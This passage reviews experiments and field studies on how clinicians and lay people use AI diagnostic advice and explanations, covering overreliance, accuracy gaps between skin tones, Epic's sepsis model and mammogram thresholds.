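Correct diagnoses usually come with better explanations than wrong ones, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the diagnosis or the explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists each read 80 X-rays with advice from a model. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the advice alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a text in the style of a radiology report for 20, and with both for 20. They believed they were using four different models, but one model produced all the advice.

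Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Clinical correctness differs from both faithfulness and plausibility. For example, an explanation might accurately describe haze in the lower right lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia, regardless of what the model relied on.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the text explanations had opposite effects depending on whether the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the advice was wrong but the explanation contained a lot of correct information, the text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation. When the advice was right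 but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with the text than with the heat map. Participants who saw text seem to have been more inclined to agree with the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Combining the two forms worked better, but only when explanations were good for correct advice and poor for wrong advice. In that case, people who saw both forms were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, though the second drop fell just short of statistical significance.

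The overall effect of explanations therefore depends on how often they mislead. Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally common, so their study probably had more mismatches than their model would produce in ordinary use. They found no overall difference, but that may not hold for a product whose explanations are usually good when it is right and poor when it is wrong. A hospital could estimate how common mismatches are by asking radiologists to rate a sample of the product's explanations.

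Asking users which explanation they prefer would be less helpful, because the format that participants ranked first on average, text alone, led to the most overreliance. They ranked heat maps last and judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text.

### Boxes and example images

In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, took part in a randomised experiment comparing two kinds of explanation. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One kind of explanation used boxes to mark the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other used a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the model had found it similar to the one being read. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds.

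When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example images. Each X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder cases can't explain the drop, and the wrong advice itself must have misled many physicians.

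Boxes clearly helped people accept right advice. In a rib fracture case, 64% of physicians made the correct diagnosis with a box and 46% with an example image. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, since a box shows where to look for the fracture and an image of someone else's rib does not. But physicians also accepted wrong advice faster when it came with a box. The effect on accuracy when the advice was wrong is uncertain, since by a rough calculation boxes could have made physicians anywhere from 11 points less accurate to 6 points more accurate than example images did. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

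Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) included that comparison in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. They tested 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, on 12 chest X-rays each, with advice that was right two thirds of the time. In their own method, the physician sees the model's diagnosis and four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of it. The physician is meant to compare these images with the patient's before accepting the diagnosis.

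When the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 69% with the four images, 65% with a heat map and 64% with the answer alone. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 27%, 25% and 27% respectively, so there is no sign that the images helped physicians catch errors. Solomon and colleagues conclude that their method improves accuracy, but the margins of error were 12 points or more in each direction, so the differences between the three groups of results could easily be due to chance.

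Their results also show why a study needs a group without advice. Physicians who saw no advice were right in only 24% of the cases for which the model's advice was wrong. The other groups' low accuracy in those cases doesn't show that wrong advice harmed them, because the cases were hard even without advice.

### Estimates from ten clinicians

Some models predict a number, which is rarely exactly right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied how clinicians use such predictions. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images.

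The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight is 3/4. A weight of 0 means the sonographer ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

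Nicolson and colleagues held that people should move towards the model's estimate if it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and not otherwise. By this standard, people relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images when they saw its estimate and 69.2% when they saw the explanation, again not a significant change.

The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second fall was not significant, and practice may account for some of it, because everyone completed the stages in the same order. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it. But they had not trained for this exact task, since sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart.

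Individual changes varied widely around the average. Between the last two stages, error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's share dropped from 97% to 69%. A participant whose error grew by 4.4 days said they had lost interest in the model because of the explanations and no longer looked at its estimates.

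Some of this variation is probably chance, but people who improved more tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them, which suggests that some of it was real. Nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, although with ten participants they could have detected only very strong predictors. A department that introduced these explanations for everyone might slightly improve its average accuracy while making some staff less accurate, and it would have no obvious way to identify those people in advance.

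### Advice split into parts

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows most clearly how accuracy can rise without better detection of errors. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The participants were ordinary buyers, and experts may respond differently, as Xu and colleagues found for skin disease. But the experiment was larger than most studies of clinicians.

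Splitting the advice into separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%. It also lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. The net effect on accuracy was small:

0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points

This gain was not statistically significant, but the changes in how people treated right and wrong advice were. If people reacted the same way in a subgroup where the model was right less than about 55% of the time, the split advice would make them less accurate.

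Written explanations did somewhat better. With them, people followed 74.6% of right advice, up from 69.9%, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%, though the drop could be chance. But people's response to the explanations did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped people judge the advice.

The table compares the share of correct decisions in the three experiments that report it for right and wrong advice separately.

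| Participants | What they saw | Advice right | Advice wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 physicians | Advice and example image | 85% | 26% |
| | Advice and box | 93% | 24% |
| 69 physicians (Solomon and colleagues) | No advice | 45% | 24% |
| | Advice alone | 64% | 27% |
| | Advice and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| | Advice and four example images | 69% | 27% |
| 240 car buyers (Mishra and colleagues) | Advice alone | 68% | 44% |
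| | Split advice and explanations | 77% | 35% |

More elaborate displays tended to raise the figures for right advice, but none clearly raised the figures for wrong advice. For the car buyers, each point gained on right advice came with a loss of 0.88 points on wrong advice, compared with a loss of one point if they had simply become more willing to follow all advice. Even with both additions, they were right about 67% of cars, while the advice was right about 75%.

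### Reviews of many experiments

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. People may still do better with AI than without it. The radiologists given GPT-4's reasoning were more accurate than those without support, and the sonographers improved greatly when they saw the model's estimates, but in both experiments the model alone did better still. Another meta-analysis they cite found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement.

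Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, seem to reach a more favourable conclusion. They reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But some of these improvements came mainly from the predictions. In one study they counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The gain from adding heat maps to the predictions was not statistically significant.

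Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy.

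The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, partly because they lowered the rating of any study with few clinicians. About three quarters of the studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, but very few checked whether explanations also increased trust in wrong predictions.

### Remedies for overreliance

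The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit both used methods designed to prevent overreliance. One made the advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court. Two studies are too few to show that such methods work in general, but their results are more encouraging than those for ordinary explanations.

A common proposal is to make experts commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which requires people to think before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but required more effort. It is less clear how well this works for experts. The 220 physicians had to open each X-ray before they saw the advice, and wrong advice still misled many of them. However, they did not have to record a diagnosis first, and doing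 so might have made them think harder.

Committing first may also make people less willing to accept right advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed their own hypotheses, but did little if they came later. In the first example of 100 cases, only the model was right in 20 and only the expert in ten. If committing first lowered the switching rate by ten percentage points, the keeping rate would have to rise by 20 points to keep overall accuracy the same. In the subgroup, where those numbers were reversed, a rise of five points would be enough. Committing first is therefore most useful where experts are better than the model.

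In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, in two quiz tournaments. Teams always answered before seeing suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Someone who always chose the right suggestion when either system gave one would have scored only 77.6%. Teams rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion, but without a comparison group that saw the suggestions immediately, we can't tell whether answering first was the reason. Correct quiz answers are also often easy to recognise once someone suggests them, which is less true of diagnoses.

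The teams also got better at choosing between the systems. When the systems disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. They could see how each system performed on each question, whereas participants in most experiments with clinicians never learn whether the advice was right. This suggests that feedback helps people learn when to rely on a model. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn the true diagnosis, or never hear it, so a hospital would have to collect outcomes and report them to its radiologists.

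The quiz players still tended to favour explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Confidence scores were little help when the players and the systems disagreed, because the scores were poorly calibrated. Gor and colleagues therefore recommend putting the scores of different systems on a common scale.

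Mishra and colleagues suggest giving people better information about reliability. They cite experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how likely it was to be correct or learned where the model tended to fail. They also propose showing the separate verdicts only when these disagree, so that agreement can't reassure people, and telling users what the disagreement implies. Nobody has yet tested this version, and it would help only if disagreement predicted errors. The researchers designed their own experiment so that disagreement did not predict errors.

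### What stronger models might change

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. The quiz teams used systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.75. Even GPT-5.1, which advised the car buyers, is no longer among the strongest.

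Suppose a model is right in 98 of 100 cases and an expert always follows it. An explanation that exposed every error could add at most two correct decisions, while one that led the expert to replace three right answers with wrong ones would lose three. A hospital using such a model might worry more about underreliance than overreliance. But a model with high average accuracy can still be wrong often in a particular subgroup, where a way to spot its errors would be much more useful.

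Nobody knows whether a stronger model's errors would be easier or harder to spot. Its explanations might express doubt more reliably, or they might make the remaining errors more convincing. Experts would also see fewer errors, so they might become less watchful and get less practice at catching them. This is difficult to test because a radiologist who read 20 cases with a model that was right 98% of the time would usually see no errors. Researchers would have to add more wrong advice than the model normally gives, and participants who noticed might become more suspicious than they would be at work.

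## Experiments on how advice changes accuracy gaps between groups

Doctors advised by a model can be more accurate for one group of patients than for another, even when the model is equally accurate for both. They may find one group harder to diagnose, and they may follow the model more readily for one group than for the other. Researchers therefore have to measure the doctors' accuracy for each group, with and without the advice.

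### How a gap passes from a model to its users

Suppose a doctor's unaided accuracy is h, the model's accuracy is a, and their errors are unrelated. With the switching rate s and the keeping rate k from the theory above, the doctor's accuracy with advice is:

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × a × s + h × (1 − a) × k

If only h differs between the two groups, the gap between them becomes:

new gap = old gap × [a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × k]

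Equally accurate advice can't widen the accuracy gap between two groups if the doctor responds to it in the same way for both, because it multiplies the gap by a factor of at most 1. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time, and the doctor switches to its right answers in 30% of the cases they had wrong and never gives up a right answer of their own, a four-point gap shrinks to about three. If the doctor copied every prediction, the gap would disappear.

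Doctors who use a model's advice take on part of its accuracy gap between groups, and those who follow the model more take on more of the gap. If a doctor is right 20% of the time for both groups without advice, but the model is ten points less accurate for one group, the doctor's accuracy with advice will differ between the groups by (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 points.

### Dermatologists and generalists with a fair model

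Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs, drawn from a pool of 364 covering 46 diseases. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, meaning the two darkest of six standard skin types.

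For each photograph, doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw a model's suggestion, without an explanation, and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. Afterwards they learned the right answer. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who completed at least ten photographs and passed an attention check, and uses only the first ten photographs from each.

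The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two versions of the model. The weaker version was a real neural network that was right for 47% of the photographs. On the eight diseases that made up most of the pool, it was right for 56% of photographs of light skin and 58% of photographs of dark skin. The researchers made the stronger version by replacing 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

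| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading diagnosis right, unaided (eight main diseases) | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with the weaker model (eight main diseases) | 36% | 22% |
| Unaided gap between light and dark skin (all diseases) | 5 points | 3 points |
| Change in the gap with the weaker model | Not significant | 5 points wider |

Experience seems to matter for the accuracy gap when physicians diagnose without advice. Primary-care physicians who said that most or all of their patients were white were seven percentage points less likely to list the right diagnosis for dark skin than for light skin. Among dermatologists, the mix of patients made no significant difference to the gap.

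The contrast between dermatologists and generalists is less certain than the table suggests. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the two changes differ. When Groh and colleagues compared the changes directly, they found a difference of four points counting only the leading diagnosis, which could easily be chance, and a significant difference of eight points counting any diagnosis on the doctor's final list.

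Generalists diagnosed both light and dark skin more accurately with the advice, but the gap widened because their accuracy rose only about half as much for dark skin. By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy rose from about 14% to 25% for light skin and from about 11% to 17% for dark skin.

### Why the generalists' gap grew

The formula above predicts that the generalists' accuracy gap would have shrunk slightly if they had responded to the advice in the same way for both skin tones. For dark skin, they may have abandoned more correct diagnoses after seeing wrong suggestions, or adopted fewer correct suggestions.

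Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy too little to explain most of the change. Generalists' accuracy fell by 1.2 points on photographs where the model was wrong. Even if all of that loss had occurred on photographs of dark skin, it would have lowered their overall accuracy on dark skin by only about two points.

Most of the widening therefore probably came from the model's correct suggestions. To produce the estimated gains, generalists would have had to adopt about 22% of the correct answers they had missed on light skin and about 11% on dark skin. These rates are rough estimates rather than measurements by Groh and colleagues, but they suggest that the main problem was that generalists relied too little on the model for patients with dark skin.

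Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A physician who knows only the red version can easily confirm a suggestion of Lyme disease on light skin, but may dismiss the same suggestion on dark skin because the rash looks wrong. Photographs of the disease on dark skin might help such a physician more than a heat map would. Groh and colleagues examined the model's heat maps and found that they highlighted the lesion without showing what distinguished it from others.

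The screen layout also had a large effect on accuracy. The button for making the model's suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the top for half the doctors and at the bottom for the others. Moving it to the bottom lowered accuracy with advice by 7 points for generalists and 12 for dermatologists. A hospital that measures how a model affects its doctors' accuracy gaps would therefore need to test the model with the screen layout its doctors will use.

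### Explanations for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice with explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI. The detailed figures are in the preprint.

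Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark, and judged whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that ten of the model's predictions were right and two were wrong. They had trained the model to perform similarly across skin tones, which cut its accuracy gap from 9.1 points to 2.1.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One gave only the prediction and its confidence, and the others gave a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each diagnosis from the separate diagnostic model, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. The results therefore show how people respond to fluent justifications and may not apply to a model that explains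 its own diagnosis.

| Display | Change in accuracy, all advice | Advice right | Advice wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanoma barely changed, so the advice reduced false alarms but did not help people find more cancers.

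Written explanations produced the largest gain when the advice was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI gives about the same two figures for the published version, 13% and 21%. The displays did not differ significantly overall, but the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction and confidence alone. This suggests that the text made people follow the model more whether or not it was right.

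This matters when a model is less accurate for some groups. If people responded to advice as they did in this experiment, and a model were right for 90% of one group and 50% of another, written explanations would raise users' accuracy by about 10 points in the first group and lower it by about 4 in the second. Showing only the prediction and its confidence would raise accuracy by about 6 points in the first group and lower it by about 3 in the second. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy would therefore be about 14 points with written explanations, compared with about 9 without them.

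### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had a harder task. They typed their own diagnoses for 12 photographs. Most showed one of four diseases that doctors had diagnosed less accurately on dark skin in earlier research. The model's average accuracy on test images of these diseases was below 50%, with each disease weighted equally. The researchers again selected photographs to raise its accuracy, so that about 79% of its advice would be right.

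Without advice, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the model's errors because they check its advice against their own knowledge.

However, these physicians had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could reverse. Only those who answered before seeing the advice, roughly half of the 153, could show a change of mind. Together they would have seen about 190 wrong predictions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with about 22 correct diagnoses in those cases, or five or six for each kind of display. Even if the wrong advice had reversed all of them, accuracy would have fallen by only 11.5 points. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were right 73% of the time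 unaided, and biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11.5 points.

Wrong advice can also lead a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, generalists whose own three diagnoses were all wrong made the model's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 14% of the time. The patient is worse off if the new diagnosis leads to a more harmful treatment.

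The experiment doesn't show which display is best for physicians. Zewe reports that they performed best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 when a written explanation was added. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of leaving out the explanation to 4.4 in favour of including it. One result did favour written explanations, as the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with them, compared with 0.08 when physicians worked unaided.

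### Expertise and order

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They called a participant deferential if the participant answered correctly only when the advice was correct. After statistical adjustments, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

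This measure doesn't distinguish following the model from being bad at the task. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored all the advice would have about a 74% chance of being wrong in every case where the model was wrong, and so could count as deferential. If the students were less accurate unaided, more of them would count as deferential even if they followed the advice no more often than physicians did. The researchers adjusted for experience and knowledge of skin disease, but not for unaided accuracy.

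The same problem affects a finding about the lay participants. Before seeing advice, deferential participants were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but the measure would produce some difference anyway, because more accurate people are more likely to get at least one of the two wrong-advice cases right.

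Xu and colleagues also had some participants answer before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first and then reconsidered their answer after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Physicians were two points more accurate when they saw the advice first, with an interval from five points less accurate to nine points more accurate.

Seeing the advice first increased the share of lay participants who were deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians given written explanations, the increase was 19 points. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustments, so these results only weakly support Xu and colleagues' recommendation that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

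### Did the skin-tone gaps shrink?

Xu and colleagues report that advice from a fair model reduced the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin.

| | Unaided gap (95% interval) | Gap with advice (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people | 3.3 points (0.9 to 5.7) | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.1) |
| Physicians | 4.6 points (−0.4 to 9.5) | 2.9 points (−2.0 to 7.9) |

Advice did not significantly change the accuracy gap for either group. The lay participants' gap was significant without advice and not significant with it, but this doesn't show that the gap shrank, because a small change due to chance can make an estimate lose significance.

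For physicians, advice narrowed the gap by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 8.7 points to an increase of 5.3. For lay people, the preprint's figures are inconsistent. The two gaps imply a reduction of 1.6 points, but the table row for the test of the change shows an increase of 0.6. The overall gain in accuracy fits the reduction better, so the test row may contain an error. Either way, the evidence that advice narrowed the gap is weak.

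The physicians' results are also compatible with Groh and colleagues' results, since an increase of five points falls just inside the interval. Still, Xu and colleagues suggest that the two studies differed because of the accuracy of the advice. Their physicians received advice that was right about 79% of the time, while the generalists whose gap widened used the version that was right 47% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, gaps shrank in the earlier experiment too when generalists used the version that was right 84% of the time. They suggest that as a model becomes less accurate, physicians may adopt more of its wrong predictions, especially for harder images such as those of dark skin.

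The formula supports part of this explanation. If doctors respond to advice the same way for both groups, a more accurate fair model usually narrows a gap more. For Xu's physicians, the formula predicts that the gap will fall from 4.6 points to about 3.5, which is close to the reported 2.9. But it doesn't predict that a weaker fair model will widen the gap, and wrong suggestions in the earlier experiment reduced accuracy too little to explain most of the widening there.

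Another possible explanation is that doctors are less willing to follow a weaker model when they can't check its advice themselves. Groh and colleagues found that when both versions made the same suggestion for a photograph, generalists changed their list of diagnoses 61% of the time with the stronger version and 54% with the weaker one. They had probably learned from earlier cases how often each version was right. If the weaker version made them more cautious mainly when diagnosing dark skin, it would widen the accuracy gap even if its wrong suggestions did no harm.

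Researchers could test both explanations with the data from the earlier experiment, which assigned the two versions at random. Groh and colleagues have made those data available. Researchers could compare how the gap changed among doctors who used each version, and calculate how often doctors adopted right suggestions and accepted wrong ones for each skin tone. Xu's explanation predicts that generalists using the weaker version accepted more wrong suggestions on dark skin, while the alternative predicts that they adopted fewer right ones.

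A new experiment could show physicians the same photographs with advice at several levels of accuracy. If each physician again judged 12 photographs, the experiment would need about four times as many physicians at each level as Xu and colleagues had in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap.

### Explanations that might expose bias

Neither experiment shows whether explanations narrow or widen the gap between skin tones, because Groh and colleagues provided no explanations, and Xu and colleagues combined all four displays when they compared skin tones. Research outside medicine addresses explanations and fairness more directly. Raees and Papangelis cite one study, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024). Another, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*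 (2023), distinguishes protected features, such as gender, from proxies that correlate with them.

Because of this distinction, an explanation could help people correct one form of bias while making another look legitimate. Suppose a bank's model gives women lower scores than equally reliable men. If the explanation lists gender as a reason for a refusal, a loan officer has an obvious cause for concern. If it lists part-time work, which is more common among women, the officer may see a sensible financial reason and accept the refusal.

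An officer who notices the bias still has to decide which predictions to override. Suppose the model recommends refusing loans to 40 women, 15 of whom would have repaid, and its explanations list gender as a reason each time. Reversing all 40 recommendations would correct 15 errors and create 25 new ones. A counterfactual that changed only the recorded gender could show which recommendations depended on it, but would miss those that depended on a proxy for gender, such as part-time work.

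## Observation of models in use

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the cases and often decided how much of the advice would be wrong. In a working hospital, the people using the model see the natural mix of patients and are responsible for what happens to them. Observing models there can reveal problems that nobody thought to build into an experiment, but the causes are harder to identify because nobody assigns patients, equipment or advice at random.

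### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients by their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis:

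sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

share of alerts that were correct = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Clinicians learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to definitions. Epic had used billing records to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores made after a clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition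 that matters less to patients.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises when a doctor orders antibiotics can predict the diagnosis well and still be useless to that doctor. A faithful explanation could expose this fault, since a doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of the list would realise that the alert reflected their own decision.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

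| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. But the second version still needs local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the definition before it had one. With those cases included, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

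The differences in AUROC may come partly from the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at the Mass General Brigham health system. AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and such people are easy to rank below the very sick. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with about a day at the other two sites. A hospital that wants the model for its wards should therefore calculate AUROC on ward patients.

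TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's models, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and pointed to the results from the four health systems. That reply is fair for hospitals that have switched, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

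### When an alert changes the record

Once clinicians can see a model's alerts, the alerts can affect the records that researchers later use to judge the model. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had deteriorated. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient is recorded as having sepsis and the alert counts as correct. An alert can also count as false because it led to early treatment and the patient's organs never deteriorated.

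Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the four systems switched versions. All four had already been using the first version for alerts, so the switch itself probably caused little distortion. The unchanged rates don't rule out distortion that began years earlier with the first version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for almost six months without showing clinicians its scores. It scored patients every 15 minutes. Its AUROC still depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one used for public health statistics.

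The researchers also recalculated AUROC under the research definition using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that the model often detected sepsis after a doctor had begun to suspect it. However, excluding scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, and the four-system study found only a small drop after a similar correction. A silent trial like this one measures accuracy more cleanly, but it can't show what clinicians would do with the alerts.

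### Mammograms from different scanners

A model's scores can shift when the equipment changes, even if the patients and the software stay the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model that reads mammograms. They set its threshold using images from about 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care.

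In the first two weeks, the model flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The model still ranked images well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and new images, but its original threshold was too low. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem, as in the example of the halved pneumonia scores.

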